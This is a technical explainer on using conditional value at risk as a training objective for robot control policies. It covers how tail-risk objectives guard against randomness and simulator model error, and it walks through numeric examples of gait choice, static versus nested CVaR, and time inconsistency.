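# CVaR objectives for robot control: robustness to randomness and model error, and transfer to physical robots

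## Robot policies, two kinds of uncertainty, and the measurement of tail risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases. For a robot, it might be the mean cost of the worst tenth of its runs, whereas the ordinary objective is the mean cost of all runs. The measure comes from finance, where banks use it to estimate their potential losses in bad markets. Robotics researchers adopted it because a robot that does well on average can still occasionally fail badly, for example by falling down stairs. They want protection against both bad luck and errors in the simulated or mathematical model used to build the controller.

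### Policies, returns and training in simulation

Researchers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in some state (its joint angles, its speed, the shape of the ground) and takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, and these transition probabilities are the robot's dynamics. Each step also brings a reward or a cost, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A physical robot's sensors measure its state imperfectly, so the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable version, in which the robot acts on a belief about its state that it updates from past observations.

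A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its inputs include the body's velocity, the joint positions, samples of the ground height around the robot and the speed that an operator commands. Its outputs are target positions for the joints. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over one run. A cost is the same kind of sum with the sign reversed, so a higher cost is worse. Both vary from run to run, even under the same policy, and a risk-neutral designer looks only at the average.

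Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. It needs so many failed attempts that most training happens in simulation, where a graphics processor can run thousands of robots at once and falls damage no hardware. Actor-critic methods train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the future return from a given state.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for legged robots, is a method of this type. After a batch of simulated steps, it computes how far each step beat the critic's prediction, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $V$ the critic's estimate. An action's advantage is a weighted sum of $\delta$ over that step and the ones after it. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It keeps these updates small by clipping the objective, so that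 raising an action's probability by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, or cutting it below $1-\varepsilon$ times its old value, brings no further improvement. In the standard algorithm $V$ estimates the average return, so a rare disaster affects it only in proportion to its probability.

### Randomness in the world and uncertainty about the model

Suppose a four-legged robot has to cross a wet courtyard. A gust of wind or a loose stone would upset some crossings and not others, even if the designers had a perfect description of the robot, the wind and the paving. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty.

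Suppose that the designers set the friction coefficient in their simulator to 0.8, but the wet stone has a coefficient of 0.5. This model error affects every crossing in the same direction. The designers' ignorance of the right value is uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty. They could remove it by spending an afternoon measuring the friction with a force gauge, unlike the uncertainty caused by the wind.

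Aljalbout and colleagues list randomness and model error separately among the things simulators get wrong. Their stochasticity category includes surface variations and debris that unpredictably disturb a walking or wheeled robot. Their parameterisation category covers wrong values for friction, mass or inertia, some of which are hard to measure and drift over time. In practice the two are harder to separate. Friction varies randomly from one paving stone to the next, and the designers may also have misjudged its mean, which is model error. Model error can also concern the randomness itself, as when a simulator represents gusts and slips as simple Gaussian noise although the real disturbances come in correlated bursts.

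The usual objective, expected total cost, ignores both the spread of costs and their sensitivity to modelling errors, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) observe in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. Earlier work handled the two separately, with risk-sensitive methods that replaced the average with a measure of risk and robust methods that prepared for the worst of a set of plausible models. Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR accounts for both at once, within a limited budget of model error.

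### The sim-to-real gap and domain randomisation

A policy that walks well in simulation often walks less well on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues call the mismatch between the simulated and the physical environment the reality gap, and the resulting difference in a policy's expected return the performance gap:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

where $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. The loss of performance is what matters for CVaR, and "sim-to-real gap" has that meaning here. (Taken literally, a policy that fell over at once in both worlds would have no gap at all, so one needs the real return beside it.)

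Simulators differ from physical robots in many ways, most of them mundane. They treat links as perfectly rigid and contacts as points, although real materials bend and deform. They tend to assume that motors respond instantly, and they rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the available torque. Real robots also have communication delays. Training makes the problem worse because the optimiser searches for whatever scores well, and a gait that works only under the simplified physics scores as well as a sound one.

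One remedy is a better simulator. Another is to accept that the simulator is wrong and train a policy that does not depend on its details. The most popular way to do this is domain randomisation, in which designers generate many simulated worlds and randomly draw the friction, masses, delays, sensor noise and other properties of each. They train one policy to cope with all of them, in the hope that the physical world will look like one more draw. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies quantities such as object masses, joint friction and contact forces. Dynamics randomisation matters more for tail risk in locomotion.

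The method took hold in robotics around 2017. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) credits Sadeghi and Levine's 2017 work on navigation as one of two seminal papers, and describes the method as a form of regularisation that keeps the network from overfitting to any single simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues count dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing among its successes.

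Domain randomisation turns uncertainty about the model into randomness during training. The designers do not know the friction, so the simulator draws it at random, and it varies by chance as gusts of wind do. The designers must choose the range of values, and if the real friction lies outside it, the training offers no assurance. The objective is also still an average, taken over the randomised worlds as well as over chance events within each one. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) lists this among the method's drawbacks, arguing that aiming at average performance across those worlds gives up accuracy for robustness. For a robot that might fall, the few worlds slippery enough to bring it down may also barely change the average.

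### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A single number that summarizes a varying cost needs to fall between the average and the worst case. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) illustrates this with a car. Few passengers would be content to hear that the car does not crash on average, and a car that had to rule out every conceivable crash could never drive. Finance had already developed two measures of this kind.

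Let $Z$ be the total cost of a run and let α, the tail fraction, be the fraction of runs counted as the worst cases. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most α, and CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 0.1, VaR is the cost at which the worst tenth of runs begins, and CVaR is the average cost within that tenth. At α = 1, CVaR equals the average cost of all runs, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the maximum cost. Changing α therefore moves the objective between risk-neutral and worst-case.

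Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w} \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(Z-w)^+\right] \right\}$$

Here $w$ is a trial threshold, and $(Z-w)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it does not. Raising $w$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the first term and subtracts about $\delta P(Z>w)/\alpha$ from the second. These changes cancel when $P(Z>w)=\alpha$, which makes $w$ the value at risk. The expression then equals the threshold plus the average excess among the worst $\alpha$ fraction of cases, which is the average cost of those cases.

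Minimising the formula over $w$ also gives the value at risk, so nobody has to know it beforehand. The expression is convex in $w$, so any local minimum is also a global one. A designer can estimate the expectation from a sample of simulated runs, and can minimise over the threshold and the decision together, which makes it possible to train a policy on its tail risk.

The robot in the courtyard example now has two gaits. The fast gait has a cost of 20 in 95 of 100 crossings and 200 in the other five, which end in a fall. The slow gait always has a cost of 40.

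| | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 29 | 40 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.1 | 20 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 110 | 40 |

A designer who minimizes average cost chooses the fast gait. One who minimizes value at risk chooses it with more confidence, because falls make up only 5% of crossings and the worst tenth begins at an ordinary crossing, which costs 20. The value at risk would still be 20 if a fall cost 2,000. CVaR averages the worst ten crossings in a hundred, which are five falls at 200 and five ordinary crossings at 20, and so equals 110. The formula gives the same answer, since at $w = 20$ the average overshoot is 0.05 × 180 = 9, and 20 + 9/0.1 = 110. By this measure the slow gait is much better.

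For any α of 0.05 or more, the fast gait's CVaR is 20 + 9/α. The choice flips at α = 0.45, where this equals 40, so a designer who averages over more than the worst 45% of crossings still prefers the fast gait. As α falls from 1 to 0.05, the fast gait's CVaR rises continuously from 29 to 200, whereas its value at risk stays at 20 and then jumps to 200 just below 0.05. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is continuous in α for every distribution.

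People often describe CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost reaches the value at risk, but this description can fail when the cost distribution has jumps, as it often does for robots that either fall or do not fall. With the fast gait, every crossing costs at least 20, the value at risk, so that conditional average is 29, the same as the average over all crossings. The average over crossings that cost strictly more than 20 is 200. The correct value of 110 requires splitting the block of ordinary crossings and counting only part of it, a procedure that *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains in detail. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper avoided the issue by assuming that the loss distribution had no jumps.

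When costs follow a normal distribution, CVaR adds little because it is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.75 at α = 0.1. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problem, which fixes the expected return, minimising CVaR with normal costs leads to the same choice as minimising the variance. CVaR is more useful when costs are skewed, with low costs in many runs and very high costs in a few.

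Notation varies between papers and is easy to misread. Here α is always the share of worst cases, so a small α means caution. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for the confidence level, which is 1 − α in the notation used here, and Rockafellar and Uryasev call that level β. Schneider and colleagues use β for the share of worst cases. Theoretical papers mostly use costs, where the bad tail is the high one. Experimental papers mostly report returns, where the bad tail is the low one and CVaR is the average of the lowest returns. For example, the fast gait, scored as returns of −20 and −200, has a CVaR of −110.

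### Coherence, and the case for such measures in robotics

In finance, a risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions. If one option costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a fixed cost must raise the risk by that amount. Doubling all costs must double the risk. The combined risk of two ventures must not exceed the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity). Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR meets all four for any distribution of outcomes.

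Value at risk is not subadditive. If three robots cross the courtyard independently, all in the fast gait, each has a value at risk of 20 at α = 0.1, so an owner who assessed them separately would set aside 60. But the chance that at least one of them falls is about 14%, more than a tenth, so the value at risk of the combined bill is 240, four times as much. The CVaR of the combined bill is about 253, below the 330 obtained by adding the three robots' individual CVaRs of 110 each.

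Majumdar and Pavone apply this reasoning to robots. They imagine a certification agency that requires an owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs a robot may cause, and ask what rules a sensible agency would use to set the deposit. They add two conditions to the four. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits, and two tasks with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit. CVaR meets all six conditions, as do the average and the worst case.

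Mean plus variance, which was popular in robotics, meets only the last of the six conditions. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44, so a robot that minimised this score would choose the second. They also cite a theorem that every measure meeting all six conditions is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α.

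A sceptic can reply that a designer who dislikes falls need only raise the penalty for them. This works in the courtyard example, where the slow gait also has the lower average at any penalty above 420 per fall. Majumdar and Pavone answer that such adjustments soon turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless ones can produce irrational behaviour.

Their argument has limits, some of which they concede. It assumes that costs are sums of money, whereas rewards in robot learning usually combine non-monetary terms such as speed tracking, energy use and collision penalties. They also doubt whether subadditivity means much for low-level control. A humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do one without the other, so there are no separate tasks whose risks could be combined.

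CVaR is hard to estimate because the tail contains little data. One can estimate it by sorting the runs and averaging the worst fraction α. Acerbi and Tasche proved that this estimate converges to the true value as the number of runs grows, but with few runs it can be badly off. Sarykalin and colleagues, who favour CVaR on mathematical grounds, acknowledge that estimates of value at risk are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can perform worse on new data when the model of the tail is poor. In the courtyard, 20 test crossings in the fast gait will include no falls about 36% of the time. The estimated CVaR is then 20, which makes the fast gait look twice as good as the slow one.

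## Why a tail objective also protects against model error

At α = 0.1, the fast gait in the courtyard has a CVaR of 110, the average cost of its worst ten crossings in a hundred. Its ordinary average cost would also be 110 in a courtyard slippery enough to make the robot fall in half of its crossings instead of one in twenty. Every CVaR can likewise be read as the ordinary average cost in some less favourable world, and α limits how far that world may differ from the designers' model. Lowering a controller's CVaR therefore lowers its worst average cost across a range of worlds that differ from the model.

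### CVaR as an average under altered probabilities

Imagine an adversary who changes the probability of each outcome by multiplying it by a factor ξ. No factor may be negative or exceed 1/α, the perturbation budget. The altered probabilities must also still sum to 1, so the factors must average 1 under the original probabilities. CVaR is the highest average cost that the adversary can reach:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{0\,\le\,\xi\,\le\,1/\alpha,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1} \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]$$

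Mathematicians call this the dual form. It follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula in a few steps. Take any permitted factors ξ and any threshold $w$. Since the factors average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] = w + \mathbb{E}[\xi (Z-w)] \;\le\; w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-w)^+\right]$$

The inequality holds because replacing negative values of $Z-w$ with zero can only raise the average, and so can then replacing ξ with its maximum, 1/α. The right-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise over $w$. Its minimum is CVaR, so no permitted reweighting gives an average above CVaR. The average equals CVaR when the reweighting gives the factor 1/α to every outcome with a cost above the value at risk, 0 to every outcome with a cost below it, and the remaining probability to outcomes exactly at the value at risk.

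For the fast gait at α = 0.1, the adversary multiplies the probability of a fall by 10, from 5% to 50%. The probability of an ordinary crossing drops from 95% to 50%. The average is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110.

Now suppose the stone is wetter than the designers assumed, and the fast gait really falls with probability $q$. Its true average cost is 20 + 180$q$, while the slow gait still costs 40, so the slow gait is better once $q$ exceeds 11.1%. This threshold corresponds to the α = 0.45 at which the CVaR choice flipped, since 5% divided by 0.45 is 11.1%. Choosing a gait by its CVaR at α = 0.45 is therefore equivalent to choosing by average cost with an assumed fall rate of 11.1% instead of 5%. At α = 0.1, the assumed fall rate is 50%.

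The dual form therefore guarantees that if no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as in the model, a controller's real average cost cannot exceed its CVaR in the model. This guarantee applies to one controller at a time, because a different gait produces different outcomes with different probabilities.

### A budget for the whole run

A wrong friction coefficient changes what happens at each step of a run, and these changes accumulate in the total cost. Chow and colleagues connected the per-step changes to the total cost in Proposition 1, their paper's best-known result.

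They fix a policy and consider a run as a sequence of states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the transition probabilities along it. At each step $t$ the adversary multiplies the transition probability by a factor $\delta_t$, under the condition that the altered probabilities of all possible next states still sum to 1. The budget η applies to the product of the factors along every possible trajectory:

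$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \le \eta$$

By Proposition 1, the highest expected cost that such an adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the run's total cost at α = 1/η, where η is the adversary's budget. A budget of 10 corresponds to α = 0.1. With a budget of 1, the adversary can change nothing, and the CVaR is the plain average cost.

Multiplying all the δs along a trajectory gives a single weight ξ, and the altered probability of the trajectory is its original probability times ξ. Since ξ lies between 0 and η and averages 1, the dual form of CVaR implies that the adversary cannot raise the expected cost above CVaR.

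To prove equality, one must also show that the adversary can produce every permitted weighting of trajectories by choosing factors step by step. Grand-Clément (2026) shows this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* with the chain rule of probability. Any distribution over trajectories is a product of the conditional probabilities of each next state given the full history before it. Dividing each conditional probability by the model's transition probability gives the factor for that step. These factors generally depend on the whole history, whereas Chow and colleagues' notation, $\delta_t(x_t|x_{t-1})$, lets them depend only on the current and next state.

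An invented example makes the difference visible. A robot takes two steps on wet stone and slips on each with probability 0.1, independently. The cost is the number of slips. The average is 0.2. The worst tenth of runs consists of all the double slips, 1% of runs, and half of the single slips, 9% of runs, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1. One worst-case reweighting is this:

| First step, second step | Probability in the model | Weight ξ | Altered probability |
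|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, slip | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Slip, no slip | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| No slip, slip | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| No slip, no slip | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The step factors follow from the last column. The altered probability of a slip on the first step is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, a factor of 5.5. After a first slip, the altered probability of a second is 0.10/0.55 = 0.18, a factor of 1.82. The product, 5.5 × 1.82 = 10, uses the whole budget. The adversary halves the probability that the robot does not slip on the first step, a factor of 0.5. In that case a slip on the second step becomes certain, a factor of 10, and the product is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

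The adversary therefore treats the second step differently depending on whether the robot slipped on the first. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) implements this as a game between two learning programs, one that controls the robot and one that disturbs it. The disturbing program starts with a budget η and, after each transition, divides what is left by the factor it applied to the probability of the state that occurred. In the slip example, 10/5.5 = 1.82 remains after a first slip, and the adversary uses all of it on the second step. After a first step without a slip, 10/0.5 = 20 remains, but the adversary can use only a factor of 10 because no probability can exceed 1. This increase does not let the adversary exceed its overall limit, because the budget grows only when an outcome it made less likely occurs, and lowering one probability means raising another. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive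 and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) tracks the reciprocal of the remaining budget as an additional state variable $y$, which here moves from 0.1 to 0.55 after a slip or to 0.05 without one.

At α = 0.1, the adversary can reach the CVaR of 1.1 without a memory. All runs with a single slip have the same cost, so it can make a slip on the first step certain and leave the second step alone. At α = 0.19, the worst 19% of runs are exactly those with at least one slip, and all of them must receive the full weight of 5.26. The adversary must therefore multiply the probability of a slip on the second step by 1 if the robot slipped on the first step and by 10 if it did not. If the robot regains its normal stance between the two steps, its state no longer shows whether it slipped. An adversary whose factors depend only on the current state must then use the same factor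 in both cases, and it reaches at most about 60% of the true CVaR of 1.05. Proposition 1 holds as an equality if the factors may depend on the history, or if the state records enough of it.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) confirms that a step-by-step calculation with a running budget gives the exact CVaR of a policy that chooses its actions from the current state alone. The calculation can be wrong when the policy also depends on the remaining budget, which matters for algorithms that search for the best policy.

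One can also apply the dual form to whole trajectories instead of individual steps. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a diffusion model, which generates an entire trajectory at once by gradually removing noise. They steer the model towards low-return trajectories, using a smooth penalty to approximate membership of the worst fraction α, and train the policy on the results. Their stated motive is that simulated physics can never reproduce reality perfectly. They report that the method beats other robust learning methods when the robots' physical parameters change, but they ran all of these tests in simulation.

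### Why not allow the worst at every step

An older approach to model error, from robust control, is the robust Markov decision process. The designer specifies a set of plausible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate and looks for the policy with the best worst-case average performance. To keep the problem solvable, most work assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning that an adversary's choice of probabilities in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. One can then find the worst case one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the run.

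Suppose every transition probability can rise to at most 1/α times its estimated value at every step, with no limit on the total increase over the run. Osogami (2012) showed in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that minimising the worst-case expected cost is then equivalent to minimising nested CVaR. Nested CVaR applies CVaR at each time step to the cost of that step plus the risk-adjusted cost of the steps that follow, whereas static CVaR, the subject so far, is applied once to the total cost of the run.

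In the slip example, this adversary may multiply the slip probability by 10 on both steps. Both slips become certain and the expected cost is 2.0, the worst possible outcome. It has given the double slip a weight of 100, where the trajectory-wide budget stops at 10. The gap widens with the length of the run:

| | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of slips | 0.2 | 1 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.85 |
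| Nested CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2 | 10 |

A robot that plans for ten slips in ten steps will probably not walk at all. Chow and colleagues make the same point about rectangular models in general, and describe their own budget as a rule that the worst cannot happen every time. One of their reviewers objected that this depends on the size of the budget. The reviewer is right in the slip example, because at α = 0.01 the budget is 100 and the static adversary can also make both slips certain.

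Grand-Clément points out that the value of nested CVaR can also depend on when costs are revealed, not only on their distribution. If the robot's model treated the two steps as one transition with four possible outcomes, nested CVaR would be 1.1 instead of 2.0, even though the number of slips would have the same distribution. Under fairly general assumptions, the plain average and the worst case are the only coherent measures that avoid this. A designer who doubles the control frequency may therefore make the controller more cautious without changing α.

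Nested CVaR is much easier to compute than static CVaR. The static version leads to a robust problem whose constraints link different states and times, and Grand-Clément expects such problems to be hard in general. Chow and colleagues were more hopeful, citing a 2012 result by Mannor, Mebel and Xu that a robust problem stays tractable if the number of deviations along a trajectory is limited. They built a value-iteration algorithm on their own perturbation budget, but the claim that it was optimal later proved false. The correspondence between risk and robustness extends beyond CVaR. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) treats robust control as a game in which nature responds to the controller, and identifies cases where the solution also minimises a coherent risk measure.

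Neither kind of adversary closely resembles a robot with the wrong mass, because a real mass error is the same at every step. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Iyengar (2005) distinguished static from dynamic adversaries. A static adversary must use the same transition probabilities each time the robot returns to the same state and action, while a dynamic one may change them. (This use of "static" is unrelated to static CVaR.) Iyengar proved that the two do equal damage to a policy that depends only on the current state, since the dynamic adversary's best reply to such a policy never changes. But his result assumes a rectangular set, which lets the adversary make the robot heavy in one posture and light in the next, unlike any physical robot.

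The trajectory-wide budget permits constant errors, among many others. Suppose the true slip probability is $q$ on both steps, instead of 0.1. The weight on a double slip is then $(q/0.1)^2$, which stays within a budget of 10 as long as $q$ is below about 0.32. At that limit, the real average is 0.63 slips, well under the CVaR of 1.1. So for a steady error within the budget, CVaR is a safe but rather pessimistic estimate.

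### Failures that the model never produces

The budget's protection is limited because it can only multiply the model's probabilities, so a failure with probability $p$ in the model can count for at most $p$/α. If the robot falls in one simulated run in a thousand, CVaR at α = 0.05 allows for a fall rate of up to 2%. If the real rate is 10%, the guarantee no longer applies.

Osogami criticises a single α as inflexible for a related reason. A small α ignores favourable outcomes entirely, while a large one may not raise the probability of bad outcomes enough. He proposes a more general rule, equivalent to a weighted average of CVaRs at several values of α, which can greatly raise the probability of rare disasters and still give good outcomes some weight. For example, an equal mixture of α = 1 and α = 0.01 would raise the probability of the fall from 0.1% to about 5%, compared with 1% for CVaR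 at α = 0.1.

CVaR can't protect against an outcome to which the model gives zero probability, because zero times any factor is still zero. Grand-Clément builds this limit into the definition of the adversary's choices, and Godbout and Durand note the same property. For example, the slow gait never falls in the designers' model, so its CVaR is 40 at every α, and changing α would not have revealed the risk of a fall. If moss on the real paving makes it fall in one crossing in ten, at the usual cost of 200, its true average cost is 56.

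A deterministic simulator produces a single trajectory for each policy and starting state. The return has only one possible value, so its CVaR equals its average, and training with a CVaR objective gives the same controller as training on the average. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues assume random transitions because the adversary in their method can only shift probability among next states that were already reachable. They suggest simulators for sim-to-real work as a natural setting for the method, because the user has almost complete control over the transitions.

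The policy itself may be random, as when a learning algorithm tries random actions during training. Reweighting that randomness prepares the robot for its own unlucky actions. This may also prepare it for some motor errors, but hardly for errors in its model of the floor. Godbout and Durand restrict their analysis to deterministic policies to separate the risk from the policy's randomness from the risk in the environment.

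Chow and colleagues offer a simulation as evidence of robustness. A vehicle crosses a terrain map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and each move has a 0.05 probability of going to a random neighbouring cell. Each move adds 1 to the cost, and hitting an obstacle adds 40 and ends the run. On the original map, they computed a risk-neutral policy, which minimises average cost, and a policy that minimises CVaR at α = 0.11. They then randomly displaced obstacles, each by one cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps. Out of 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's cost was about 4% higher, at 18.9 against 18.1.

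Proposition 1 does not explain this result, because a displaced obstacle causes a crash in a cell that was free on the original map, where the model gave a crash zero probability. The likely explanation is that the CVaR policy kept its distance from all obstacles because random moves could push the vehicle sideways into them, and the same distance was enough when the obstacles moved by a cell. The policy would presumably have been less protected against a model error that does not resemble a sideways push, such as a slope missing from the map. The experiment also displaced the obstacles at random, whereas the theory concerns the worst case, and the comparison is reported for only one map and one α.

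### Small errors at every step

Long runs use up a budget quickly. Legged robots often take a new action 50 times a second, so a run of 20 seconds has 1,000 steps. At α = 0.05 the budget is 20, and spread evenly over the run it allows a factor of 20^(1/1000), or about 1.003, per step. To allow even 1.01 per step, α would have to be about 0.00005, and estimating such a tail would take hundreds of thousands of runs. (These figures, like the others in the rest of this discussion, are back-of-envelope arithmetic and not published results.)

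Spreading the budget evenly over the time steps is a hard test, and the protection is much better against errors about rare events. Suppose that the model gives a slip a probability of 0.001 per time step, or one slip per run on average, and that the true rate is twice as high. Each slip doubles the weight of a trajectory, but each step without a slip lowers it slightly, and over 1,000 steps these reductions multiply to about 0.37. Only runs with six or more slips exceed the budget of 20, and at the true rate these make up about 1.7% of runs. If costs are never negative, the real average cost can therefore exceed the model's CVaR by at most about 1.7% of the largest possible cost. A designer who misjudges the frequency of rare accidents by a factor of two is thus reasonably well protected at α = 0.05.

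A wrong mass, by contrast, can nearly exhaust the budget in a single time step. Suppose a robot accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, gaining 20 millimetres per second in each step. If it is 2% heavier than in the simulator, it gains about 0.4 millimetres per second less. Suppose also that the simulator is nearly deterministic, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 millimetres per second. The typical outcome for the real robot then lies four standard deviations from the simulator's prediction, and is about 3,000 times as likely in reality as in the simulator. That is nearly all of the budget for α = 0.0003, and a second step brings the ratio to about nine million.

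Other risk measures have the same limitation. The entropic value at risk, a relative of CVaR for which Grand-Clément gives the corresponding robust problem, limits the expected logarithm of the factors, summed over the run, to log(1/α). This makes it more tolerant than CVaR of rare, extreme trajectories. At α = 0.05 the limit is 3.0. The doubled slip rate adds up to only 0.39, but the heavier robot reaches about 8 in a single step.

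But a difference of 0.4 millimetres per second may not affect the robot's performance at all. The budget measures how easily one could distinguish the model from reality using a recording of a run, not how much worse the robot performs in reality. If a model error exceeds the budget, the guarantee no longer holds, but the controller may still perform well.

It is also unclear how a designer should set α. One of Chow and colleagues' reviewers called the error budget "non-intuitive/non-realistic" and asked whether it did anything beyond helping the mathematics. Chow and colleagues replied that the usual alternative, which estimates a confidence interval for each state and assumes the worst value in every one, is often too conservative for practical use. They conceded that relating the budget rigorously to a statistical model of parameter errors would need further work. Their paper has no formula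 for turning known tolerances, such as mass to within 2% and friction to within 0.1, into an α.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, take another route from model error to CVaR, one that does not need a budget. They bound the return that a policy loses when the transition probabilities change:

$$\left|J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) - J_{\hat{\mathcal{M}}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{TV}}\; \hat{V}$$

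Here $J_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $J_{\hat{\mathcal{M}}}$ are the policy's expected returns before and after the change. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest total-variation distance between the old and new transition probabilities, which ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). $\hat{V}$ is the gap between the expected returns from the best and worst states. The designer cannot influence $D_{\text{TV}}$, but training can reduce $\hat{V}$ by raising the expected returns from the worst states. Optimising for the worst state alone would make the policy too pessimistic, and that state's value is hard to estimate, so Ying and colleagues constrain the CVaR of the return instead.

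This bound covers outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. The dual form does not cover these. However, the step to CVaR is partly heuristic. Ying and colleagues prove that the tail average of returns is a lower bound on the tail average of the values of starting states, but their formula involves the worst state anywhere. The bound is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, its multiplier is 198. For the robot that is 2% too heavy, the total-variation distance is about 0.95, so the bound permits a loss of nearly 190 times the gap between the best state and the worst.

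In both accounts, the heavier robot is a problem because the simulator allows too little variation in its physics. Domain randomisation of the mass adds variation, so the simulated runs include heavy robots and the adversary can raise the probability of those runs.

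## Optimising the tail of a whole run

The protection described so far applies to a given policy. Finding the policy with the lowest CVaR is harder, because the standard method for planning over many steps relies on a property that CVaR lacks.

### Why the best action depends on the past

The standard method is dynamic programming. It works backwards from the end of a run and computes, for each state $x$, the lowest expected future cost $V(x)$, using the Bellman equation:

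$$V(x) = \min_a \left\{ C(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \right\}$$

Here $C(x,a)$ is the immediate cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$, and $x'$ is the next state. The equation leaves out the costs of earlier steps because they add the same amount to every option, so they cannot change which option has the lowest average cost.

They can change which option has the lowest CVaR. Suppose the robot crosses two wet courtyards in a row, with the same costs as before, and has to use the fast gait in the first. It then chooses its gait for the second, and can base its choice on whether it fell in the first.

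| After a clean first crossing | After a fall | Average total cost | CVaR of total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 58 | 220 |
| Slow | Slow | 69 | 150 |
| Slow | Fast | 68.5 | 144.5 |
| Fast | Slow | 58.6 | 225.5 |

The lowest CVaR comes from walking slowly after a clean crossing and fast after a fall. A run that starts with a fall has a total cost of at least 220 and is among the worst tenth whatever happens next. Only its average cost still matters, and the fast gait has the lower average cost. After a clean crossing, a fall would push the run into the tail, so the more cautious slow gait is better.

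An engineer might reasonably object to a robot that takes more risks after a fall. The designers would also abandon this plan if they recomputed the CVaR at α = 0.1 once the robot was back on its feet, because they would get 110 for the fast gait and 40 for the slow one. This problem is called time inconsistency.

Nested CVaR avoids it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, define this measure with a recursion, which for costs reads

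$$V(x) = \min_a \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(x,a) + \gamma V(x')\big)$$

This is the Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the average, and ordinary dynamic programming solves it. The resulting policy uses the slow gait in both courtyards, which gives a static CVaR of 150 instead of 144.5. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly. A designer who wants to control the average of the worst tenth of whole runs therefore has to accept some time inconsistency.

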